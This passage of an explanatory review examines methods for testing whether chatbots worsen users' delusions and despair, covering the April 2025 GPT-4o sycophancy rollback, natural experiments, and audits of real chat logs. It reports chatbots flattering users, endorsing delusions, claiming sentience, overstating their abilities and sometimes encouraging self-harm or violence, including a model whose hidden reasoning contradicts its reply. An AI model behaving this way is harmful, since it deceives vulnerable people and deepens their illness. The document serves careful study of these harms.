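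A small difference in average depression scores can also mean a large difference in how many people are severely depressed. If scores followed a bell curve, raising the average by 0.37 standard deviations would double the share of people above a cutoff that 5 percent of ChatGPT users exceed.

Requiring heavy use may have made the groups more alike, since someone who spends three hours a week with ChatGPT may resemble a Replika user more than a typical ChatGPT user does. The survey also didn't measure psychosis. Its closest questions were about beliefs concerning AI, where the groups differed more, with 27.7 percent of Replika users thinking that some AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9 percent of ChatGPT users. People with that belief may choose Replika, or Replika may encourage the belief, and a single survey can't show which. The separate question of whether Replika affects its users'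 mental health calls for a comparison with matched controls.

### Why the raw difference does not identify a cause

Suppose a general assistant validates delusions in 10 percent of conversations and a companion app does so in 50 percent. The two products differ in both model and prompt, so researchers have seen only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Assistant prompt | Companion prompt |
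|---|---|---|
| General assistant's model | 10% | ? |
| Companion app's model | ? | 50% |

The observed failure rates, 50 percent for the companion app and 10 percent for the general assistant, fit three explanations. If the prompt is responsible, the general assistant's model would also fail 50 percent of the time when prompted to act as a companion. If the model is responsible, the general assistant's model would still fail only 10 percent of the time as a companion, and the companion app's model would fail 50 percent of the time as a plain assistant. If only the combination of the companion app's model and prompt is dangerous, both of these untested pairings would fail 10 percent of the time.

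If companion apps tend to share several features, testing more of them won't show which feature explains their responses. In Brewster and colleagues' sample, the median companion platform had 1.8 million visits a month, compared with 152 million for the general assistants. Only 7 of the 15 companion platforms had a policy on self-harm, while all 10 general assistants did. The companion companies may also have had weaker models or spent less on safety. Because companies change their apps, two audits of the same app may not have tested the same model.

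Liao and colleagues call the companion apps' harm "structural", but they accept that their data can't show whether it comes from system prompts, training, product design or something else. Their three Character AI characters, a therapist, a bully and a best friend, all ran on the same default model and had similarly high failure rates. This suggests that something the characters shared mattered more than the differences between them. None of them was a plain assistant, so the comparison can't show what would happen without a companion or role-play persona.

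### One model with two prompts

A better experiment would run the same model with an assistant prompt and a companion prompt of equal length, both containing the same safety instructions. The companion prompt would add a name, a personal history and affection for the user. It must not tell the model to agree with the user, because the experiment would then mostly show that models follow instructions.

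Researchers would test each of the two prompts with the same set of matched user personas. For example, two simulated users could be the same age and both believe that their neighbours are poisoning them, but one would come to the chatbot for company and the other for practical help.

| | User seeking company | User seeking practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Companion prompt | Same model, same belief | Same model, same belief |
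| Assistant prompt | Same model, same belief | Same model, same belief |

Comparing the prompts for the same users shows the effect of the prompt, and comparing users with different purposes under the same prompt shows the effect of purpose. A larger difference between prompts among users seeking company would suggest that the companion prompt does more harm to them than to other users. The researchers would repeat the experiment with hopeless conclusions, distress alone, and unusual claims that are true.

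Existing studies offer methods for building such users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines different vulnerabilities with different intentions and tests the resulting users on nine general chatbots. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), each of 1,584 invented users appears in nine variants, one for each combination of three types of crisis and three ways of running the conversation. A user's variants share the same underlying conversation history, so differences between them can't come from the user's earlier life or chats.

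Researchers would need about 200 independent conversations with each prompt to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 20 percent. They should use many personas, because they would learn little about other users from repeated runs of one persona.

To test the effect of role-play training, researchers could train one copy of the model to stay in character and compare it with a matched control copy. Running each copy with both prompts would fill all four cells of the earlier table, but the result might not apply to Replika's model.

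Researchers could also approximate the missing combinations with commercial products. Character AI lets users create characters, so researchers could create a plain assistant there and send the same messages to it and to a companion character. They could also give GPT-5.5 a companion prompt through its API. Each company's hidden instructions and filters might remain in place, but that would be useful on Character AI, because if the plain assistant validated delusions as often as the app's best friend character, the companion persona could not be the main reason for the app's failures.

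## Model updates and rollbacks as natural experiments

Companion apps and general assistants differ in their users as well as their models, but when a company updates the model inside one product, most of the users stay the same from one day to the next. Researchers can treat the update as a natural experiment, a change made for other reasons that they analyse as if it were a trial. They can examine whether the chatbot's replies changed and, separately, whether its users' condition changed.

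### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case, an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

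OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version while others keep the old one. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version. Employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) said users were also more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

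This is good evidence that an update can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about delusions and despair. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, gives failure rates for the two versions. The faulty version also can't explain some of the best-known cases. Adam Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update, and Alice Carrier died in July, more than two months after the rollback.

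Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. Comparing the four days of the withdrawn update with the weeks around them would therefore set a very sycophantic model against a somewhat sycophantic one, and would probably understate the effect of sycophancy.

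### Several changes in one update

The update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, because together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

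A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal, with weight *w*, and the thumbs signal, with weight 1 − *w*. The main signal scores an agreeing reply 0.5 lower than a correcting one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. The agreeing reply's overall advantage is then

−0.5*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) = 1 − 1.5*w*.

While the main signal has more than two-thirds of the weight, training discourages agreement. Below that, the same two signals encourage it.

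Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. That may well be right, but the timing can't confirm it. OpenAI introduced and withdrew all the changes together, so the episode links the fault to the update but not to any particular change. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

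OpenAI could separate the effects of the changes by retraining the model without each one. Testing all eight combinations of the three main changes would also show whether they interact. An easier first step would be to score how the versions with a single change reply to delusional and hopeless messages, if OpenAI kept those versions. Their original tests didn't measure sycophancy, so a change judged "beneficial individually" could still have been harmful.

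The emergency fix on Sunday night changed the system prompt, but users kept the new model until the rollback reached them. Scoring replies to the same messages from Saturday, Monday morning and Wednesday would show how much the new prompt helped and how much the rollback added. OpenAI says the prompt removed much of the problem but gives no figures. In The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggests that a prompt can't simply undo sycophancy that training has built into a model.

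Outsiders could have measured part of this at the time. OpenAI's API included a version that always pointed to the latest ChatGPT model, so a team that sent it the same messages every day would have seen the change of model, though perhaps not the change of prompt.

### Separating an update from a trend

Comparing averages before and after an update can mislead if the outcome was already changing. Suppose a forum has 10 posts about chatbot delusions in the first week, the count rises by one each week, and a company updates its model after week 10. The average is 14.5 posts a week before the update and 24.5 in the ten weeks after it, even if the update did nothing. *COVID-19 and psychiatric inpatient admissions at a Saudi tertiary hospital, 2017-2024* (Alotaibi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of studies that compared psychiatric admissions before and during the pandemic.

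An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the earlier trend and measuring departures from it:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *cD*ₜ + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*ₜ + error.

Here *y*ₜ is the outcome in week *t*, *T* is the time of the update, and *D*ₜ is 0 before the update and 1 after it. The coefficient *b* is the earlier trend, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is the change in slope. In the forum example, *b* is 1 and both *c* and *d* are 0, so the method correctly attributes no change to the update. It still can't distinguish the update's effect from the effect of anything else that happened at the same time, such as a surge in news coverage.

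### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version of this method on 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Software picked out recurring themes, and a language model marked the posts that contained each one. The researchers fitted a line to each theme's daily share of posts, allowing its slope to change only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They counted a change as stable if it appeared in at least half of 100 resampled versions of the data.

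| Theme | Share in January 2023 | Later share | Release at which the slope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, July 2024 |
| Poetic language, mostly AI-written | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, July 2024 |

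The shares peaked in April 2025, but the faulty update came only in the last week of that month, so it can't have caused the long rise before it.

The match with GPT-4o is less precise than it looks because the method could place a change only at a release. It would have attributed a change with any other cause to whichever release fitted best. If twelve releases were spread evenly over three years, every day would fall within about six weeks of one. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and they point out that ChatGPT's memory feature arrived in April 2024, shortly before GPT-4o. A stricter test would let the slope change on any day and check whether it still changed in mid-May.

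The posts also don't show what the chatbot said, so someone who writes that ChatGPT is better than their therapist may have received excellent advice or had a delusion confirmed. People post about what seems new or moving to them, so the share of posts on a theme can rise faster than the behaviour they describe.

The clearest reaction in the data followed the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Over the next week, 27 percent of posts complained about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30 percent of those complaints involved therapy, companionship or grief. An OpenAI study had classed only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages as related to companionship or social-emotional issues. Posts and messages aren't directly comparable, but the change probably affected attached users far out of proportion to their numbers.

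### The GPT-5 release in a companion community

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examined the same release in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with romantic AI companions, most of them on ChatGPT. The study scored the words in 41,867 posts and comments for valence (how pleasant they are) and dominance (how much control they express).

The immediate change in mood was small, but both trends reversed. Valence, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, had been rising by 0.00017 a day and then fell by 0.00033 a day. If that continued for 100 days, valence would end up 0.05 lower than the earlier trend predicted. Posts about model changes jumped by 0.85 standard deviations. Posts that shared pictures and creative prompts fell by 0.76 standard deviations according to the paper's text, but by 0.69 according to its appendix.

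The way the researchers collected the posts could have produced some of the decline. Reddit limits each request to 1,000 posts, so they took the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added others by following individual users. They collected the data between October and December, so the newest posts probably came mostly from after the release. If popular posts are more cheerful than ordinary ones, posts would seem to grow gloomier even if nobody's mood had changed.

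Lee and colleagues argue that the jump in posts about model changes makes it likely that the update caused the other changes too, but the jump only shows that members noticed the update. A slope estimated over several months also reflects later events, such as OpenAI's October update to how ChatGPT responds to distress, and the researchers describe no comparison forum that might have revealed their effects.

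The result is also hard to interpret. The forum's mood seems to have worsened after ChatGPT-5's release, even though Kirgis and colleagues found that it reinforced delusions much less than ChatGPT-4o. That doesn't show that validation had been good for the forum's members, because many of them felt that they had lost a partner. A few were pleased with the change, including one who wrote that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

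### Comparing people whose chatbot did not change

Difference-in-differences adds a group that the update didn't reach:

effect = (change in the updated group) − (change in the comparison group).

Suppose researchers count crisis posts per 1,000 users each month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the updated chatbot | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Users of another chatbot | 15 | 18 | +3 |

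The estimated effect is 3 posts, because the other 3 would presumably have appeared anyway. The method assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier months, though that doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to.

The result can depend on the choice of comparison group. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit users of AI companions with three control groups. The companion users' posting frequency rose by about 50 percent relative to one control group but did not change significantly relative to another. The study examined companion use rather than a model update, but the same problem would arise in a study of GPT-5.

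Users who switch products after an update can also bias the comparison. Lee and colleagues interviewed several people who had "ported" their companions to Claude, Grok or another chatbot by bringing over instructions and documents that described the companions. If the most distressed ChatGPT users do this after an update, they move from the ChatGPT group to the group using other products. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ChatGPT users are in crisis and half of them leave. The rate among the remaining users falls from 10 to about 5 percent, although nobody has recovered. Researchers should therefore follow the same people even if they switch, and analyse them by the product they used before the update.

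### Other updates that researchers might use

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after the protests of August 2025, then set its final retirement for 13 February 2026. The date is useful for a natural experiment because it was known in advance and applied to everyone who still used the model in ChatGPT, but the design has two weaknesses. First, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. These people had kept choosing it for months after a newer model became the default, so they were probably unusually attached to it. Second, they had two weeks or more to prepare, so some may have become distressed or moved to another product before the retirement.

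Replika's removal of erotic role play in 2023 has a different flaw as a natural experiment. It changed the companions' sexual behavior, but nobody knows whether it also changed how often they confirmed false beliefs. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that updates to Replika and another companion app, Soulmate AI, caused users significant emotional harm. That research is evidence about the effects of losing a companion or finding it altered, which a study would have to separate from the effects of a change in validation.

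Character AI's decision in late 2025 to end open-ended chats for under-18s offers a natural comparison between 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds. Because the change removed the conversations entirely, the comparison can help show whether using the chatbot harms teenagers, but not whether validation does. Some teenagers will also have given a false age or moved to another app.

App reviews are dated, so researchers can match them to updates. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI to the version available when each was posted, and found that some releases drew much more negative ratings than others. But ratings measure satisfaction, which can move in the opposite direction from safety. For example, testers of the April update liked a sycophantic model, and many users disliked GPT-5.

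### Why hospital data would miss a short update

No published study seems to have compared clinical outcomes before and after a model update. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It searched the records of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee and identified 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

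That period makes up 57 percent of the time studied, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. The excess is larger than chance would easily produce. But more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had probably become more likely to ask about them. ChatGPT appears by name in the records of only 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish that GPT-4o was the cause.

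Admissions to a single psychiatric service are too few to reveal a small effect of the April update. Suppose a service has 20 relevant admissions a week. If admissions occur independently, the weekly number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. A 5 percent rise would add one admission a week, or about half an admission over four days, which is too small to detect against that variation. Even if the rise were permanent, the service would need about six years of records on each side of the update for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

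Data from larger services make a rise in emergencies easier to detect, but not if the update lasts only a few days. *Psychiatric Emergencies in Los Angeles County* (Bruckner, Huo and colleagues, 2022) covers 98,888 emergency visits over 156 weeks, or about 634 a week. At that rate, a lasting 5 percent rise would become detectable with about ten weeks of data before the update and ten weeks after it. A four-day rise of the same size would add 18 visits to an expected 362, less than the chance variation of 19. These calculations are optimistic because real admissions also vary with seasons, holidays and bed numbers.

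Interrupted time series can clearly show very large effects. In the Italian study *Changes in youth public psychiatric service utilization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the first lockdown was associated with an immediate 71 percent fall in weekly psychiatric emergencies. A chatbot update that affects a small fraction of patients can't plausibly produce a change that large. A delusion that begins during a four-day update may also lead to an admission only weeks later, if at all. A flat admissions curve after April 2025 would therefore not show that the update was harmless.

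### Randomised groups in the company's own records

OpenAI may already have much better evidence. If it randomly assigned users to the versions in its A/B test, as is usual, people with a history of psychosis or depression would have been about equally common in both groups. Earlier illness and news coverage then could not explain a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce.

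The company could return to those conversations and score them for validation failures, which the original test didn't measure. It should also send the same messages to both versions, because the two groups' conversations will have diverged. Comparing the users' later messages would show whether people who received the more sycophantic version became more convinced of delusional beliefs or more hopeless.

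Such a test needs many users because serious signs are rare. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 0.084 percent, the company would need about 620,000 users in each group. That is about 0.12 percent of the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025, but OpenAI says only that it tested the update on a "small number" of users. People also returned more often to the more sycophantic version, which would give a classifier more messages in which to find such signs. To compare the groups fairly, the company would have to examine the same number of messages from each user.

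A staggered rollout can achieve something similar when a company intends to give everyone the update. The company randomly divides users into groups and updates one group at a time.

| Week | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old model | Old model | Old model |
| 2 | New model | Old model | Old model |
| 3 | New model | New model | Old model |
| 4 | New model | New model | New model |

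If the updated model is causing validation failures, they should rise in group A in week 2, in B in week 3 and in C in week 4. A news story would affect all three groups in the same week. Rolling the update back in stages would test whether the failures also disappear one group at a time.

The order in which users receive an update or rollback has to be random. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, free users got the older version overnight and paying users got it later the same day, according to The Decoder. Those few hours might be enough to compare the chatbot's replies on the two versions, but people who pay for ChatGPT differ from those who don't, and the gap was far too short to show any effect on illness.

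Companies could also separate the effect of validation from the shock of losing a companion by randomly assigning new users to the old model or a less validating version. New users have no attachment to the old model. If those given the less validating version did better over the following months, while long-standing users switched to it did worse at first, the loss would probably explain the difference. Messages alone would be a poor measure of how either group was doing, since people admitted to hospital may stop writing. The company would need surveys or, with users' consent, their medical records.

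## Audits of real transcripts

Researchers who have real chat logs can read what users wrote and what the chatbot answered, whereas a study of a model update can reveal only that something changed for users. They can check who first raised a delusional idea, who kept returning to it, and how the chatbot replied when someone mentioned suicide. The logs are weaker evidence about why the chatbot replied as it did, or whether a different reply would have helped.

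### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of them from a support group. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which has 5,067 messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

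After reading the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing one behaviour of the user or the chatbot, with examples of what does and doesn't count. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the threshold was 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

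To check the judge, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people labelling each one. The judge had flagged half of the messages, and the other half were random. Agreement among the three people was 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the judge and their majority was 0.57. The judge flagged too much, as the majority confirmed only 19 of the 49 flags it raised on the random messages.

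The errors were very uneven across codes, as the table shows. The rates are averages across the 19 people.

| Behaviour | Share of that speaker's messages | Flags confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
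| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figures for endorsing delusions and claiming sentience are therefore fairly trustworthy, while the one for grand significance may be several times too high.

Two of the researchers read every message flagged as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. Within three messages of a suicidal statement, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2 percent of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 percent. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. After violent statements, it encouraged violence in 33.3 percent of cases according to the paper's summary, but 17 percent according to its results section.

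The rates of encouragement are unreliable whichever figure is right. In the check, the majority confirmed only 3 of 10 flags for encouraging violence and 3 of 10 for encouraging self-harm. Only three of the 19 people wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones, so the percentages mostly reflect how a chatbot treated a few people.

The researchers recruited people who had been harmed and dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions, so these rates can't show how common such conversations are or how dangerous a validating reply is. Estimating the danger would require data on people who received validating replies and stayed well.

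### What follows a romantic message

Moore and colleagues also examined which codes tended to follow others. For each message with a given code, they compared the chance that another code appeared in the next three messages with the chance of finding it in any three messages. They report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times more likely to claim sentience.

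These are odds ratios, which exaggerate the change in probability. Romantic messages from the chatbot make up 11.5 percent of all messages, so the chance of at least one in any three messages is about 31 percent (1 − 0.885³). Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that chance to about 77 percent, or two and a half times the baseline.

Even that increase might not be a response to the user. Suppose a fifth of all messages belong to romantic conversations, in which 60 percent of messages are romantic ones from the chatbot, whatever the user has just written, and the chatbot sends no romantic messages elsewhere. Romantic messages from the chatbot then make up 12 percent of all messages, which gives a 32 percent chance of at least one in any three messages. But a user's romantic message nearly always falls within a romantic conversation, where that chance is 94 percent. The chatbot would seem to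 respond strongly to such messages even though they had no effect on it. Comparing moments within the same conversation would remove much of this problem.

The paper's finding about engagement has a similar weakness. After a romantic message from the user or the chatbot, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative position. But if two messages both come halfway through their conversations, the one with more messages left must be in the longer conversation. The analysis therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, not that they made those conversations long. Moore and colleagues accept that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

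### Who led

The researchers' summaries of the logs include examples of both. One user came to believe, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had invented a way to see into the future. Another gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. A third offered evidence against the chatbot's "emergence", including articles and friends' accounts, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people with such experiences. Moore and colleagues report that their participants' accounts agree with the logs.

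To measure the influence in each direction, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to the same 19 people's messages. Each message that endorses a delusion adds to the log-odds that later messages will do so, and the addition fades with time:

influence after *n* turns = β × e^(−λ*n*),

where β is its initial strength, λ is how fast it fades, and *n* counts the turns of the speaker being influenced. The influences of several messages add up. The table gives the influence left after one and three turns, calculated from the published values of β and λ, and the average total that had built up at any point in the logs.

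| Direction of influence | After one turn | After three turns | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts slightly longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest total effect on what it says later, which Mehta and colleagues compare to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going. If they are right, a chatbot that agreed less readily with users might still persist in a delusion once it had endorsed one. That would fit Micky Small's account, in which ChatGPT stood by its story when she questioned it.

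When the researchers then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it predicted the messages significantly less well. If users' delusional messages had been just as predictable without the chatbot's replies, it would have been hard to argue that the replies were driving the escalation. The order of events is therefore evidence for a feedback loop, but as Mehta and colleagues say, it doesn't prove causation.

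A third factor, such as the topic, can lead both the user and the chatbot to write delusional messages. The statistical model lets the baseline rate of delusion differ between people, but not between one person's conversations. Someone may ask about recipes in one chat and discuss a prophecy in another. Delusional messages from both sides will cluster in the second chat, and this clustering can inflate the model's estimate of the speakers' lasting influence on each other.

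Imperfect labels can also make a chatbot appear to influence a user's beliefs when it doesn't. Suppose a user already believes the prophecy but writes a vague message that the judge doesn't flag. The chatbot responds to the hint with an explicit endorsement, and the user's next message is explicit too. The chatbot's reply would predict that message even if it had no effect on the user's belief, because it reflected a belief that the label had missed. With about 390,000 messages, even a small spurious correlation of this kind would be statistically significant.

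### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Replaying logged conversations avoids part of this problem, because researchers can change the model while keeping the user's words. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people's logs. At each user message in a stretch, 16 models each received the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which was never added to the history. GPT-5.1 scored the replies using 16 of the codes from the earlier study.

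The table shows two of these codes for some of the models. Each column uses the conversations chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Replies that endorse a delusion | Replies that discourage self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
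| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |

As in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, the models responded very differently to the same users' messages. Newer models are not always safer, since GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions half as often as its successor GPT-4o.

The self-harm column looks worse than it is because it counts every reply in the chosen stretches, and a chatbot that has just urged someone to call a crisis line need not do so again in its next message. The code for affirming the user includes replies that nobody would object to, such as GPT-5.4 Nano congratulating a user who announces 30 days of sobriety.

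Some of the failures resemble those in the simulated conversations, where models recognized a problem but didn't act on it. A user told Qwen3.5 that they wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". In its reasoning, which the user would not normally see, the model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that it could be alive within the story. In its reply, it called the journey "the mission I was born for".

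### Why GPT-4o did better than the original transcripts

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies whose model is known. The researchers ran it again on the same histories and checked for four delusional behaviours: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, overstating its abilities and talking in metaphysical terms. But it showed these behaviours in only 50.3 percent of replies, compared with 86.2 percent in the original transcripts.

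*DelusionEval* gives selection as one reason a model may do better when it answers the same conversations again. For each behaviour, the researchers started with the 10% of conversation stretches in which it was most frequent, using a looser cutoff for rare behaviours. They then kept only the stretches in which they saw the behaviour themselves. A model's replies vary by chance, so some stretches were selected partly because the model had answered unusually badly. When it answers again, its replies will tend to be closer to its average, an effect called regression to the mean.

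Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in 30 percent of its replies, at random, whatever the user writes. Researchers divide the logs into stretches of ten replies and keep those with five or more endorsements, about 15 percent of them. In those stretches, the endorsement rate averages 54 percent. If the same chatbot answers the same messages again, it will endorse a delusion 30 percent of the time, so it will appear to have improved by 24 points even though it hasn't changed.

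The paper's other explanation is that the rerun left out parts of the original product, such as memory, the system prompt and the exact version of GPT-4o. These differences could have made the rerun look better or worse than the original. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions less in the app than through the API, which would have made the rerun look worse. But they tested it without memory, and the people in the logs may have had memory switched on. The models behind about a quarter of the original replies are also unknown.

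The original transcripts are therefore the wrong baseline for measuring progress. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours in 15.6 percent of its replies, 70.6 points below the transcripts, but GPT-4o was also 35.9 points below them, and that can't be progress. The difference between the two reruns is 34.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), which is still a large improvement but only half the drop measured against the transcripts. Similarly, the finding that every tested model endorsed fewer delusions than the transcripts is weak evidence of progress, since nearly any model would.

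Even the comparison between reruns may favour GPT-5.4. The researchers picked stretches in which the original chatbots, mainly GPT-4o, had done badly. The sample therefore probably over-represents messages that GPT-4o in particular handles badly, with no similar selection for messages that GPT-5.4 would handle badly. A random sample of stretches from the logs would make the comparison fairer, although the researchers would then have to score many uneventful conversations.

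### Longer histories

The researchers also added more of the original conversation before each stretch. With 350 additional messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. The conversation account predicts such a rise, and so does the failure-to-act account if the added messages contain delusions, but neither training account does.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of conversation length from the chatbot's imitation of its earlier bad replies by adjusting for how often those replies had shown the same behaviour. After this adjustment, each 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6, and reduced discouragement of harm by about 4. So imitation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. They didn't adjust for the user's messages, though, and a longer history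 also contains more of the user's delusion.

The rise on self-harm needs extra caution because the short and long versions of the test used different sets of stretches from the conversations. A stretch near the start of a conversation doesn't have 350 messages before it, so the researchers could include it only in the short version. The long version contains only stretches from at least 350 messages into a conversation, where users may have been more ill or harder to answer well. The researchers repeated the analysis on a fixed set of stretches for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but they would need to do the same for self-harm to be sure that length caused the increase.

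### What replay leaves out

Like a fixed script, replay can't show how the user would have responded to a different reply. If GPT-5.4 points out an error in a theory that the original chatbot called a breakthrough, the next user message in the transcript still thanks the chatbot for its praise. A model that endorses delusions in 1 percent of replayed messages might prevent nearly all delusional spirals, or its most deluded users might switch to another chatbot.

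The histories also include replies that the tested model didn't write. GPT-5.4 is given a conversation in which "it" has agreed for many messages, a situation it might rarely reach by itself. The test then measures whether a model can recover from bad replies more than whether it would have given them. Mehta and colleagues argue that recovery deserves its own tests, because even a very good chatbot will sometimes reply badly. But a developer can't use such a test to estimate its own product's failure rate.

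### Audits by companies

Only chatbot companies can search the conversations of all their users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The second figure would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment potential, which includes the potential to distort a user's view of reality. They found severe potential for such distortion in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude validated stories of persecution or grand spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users later acted on conspiracy theories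 that Claude had validated.

The two companies' almost identical figures measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, so its estimate doesn't measure how ChatGPT replied. Anthropic counted conversations and rated whether they could mislead someone. If a person has 20 conversations in a week and one of them is alarming, the rate is 100% when counted by user and 5% when counted by conversation.

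Anthropic's data are also relevant to preference training, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. These ratings came from real users, unlike the simulated feedback in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and they support the idea that people reward some replies that are bad for them. They don't show that people reward the validation of delusions in particular, because the category also includes conversations where, for example, the chatbot writes someone's romantic messages for them. Most people also never click the button, and those who do may be unusual.

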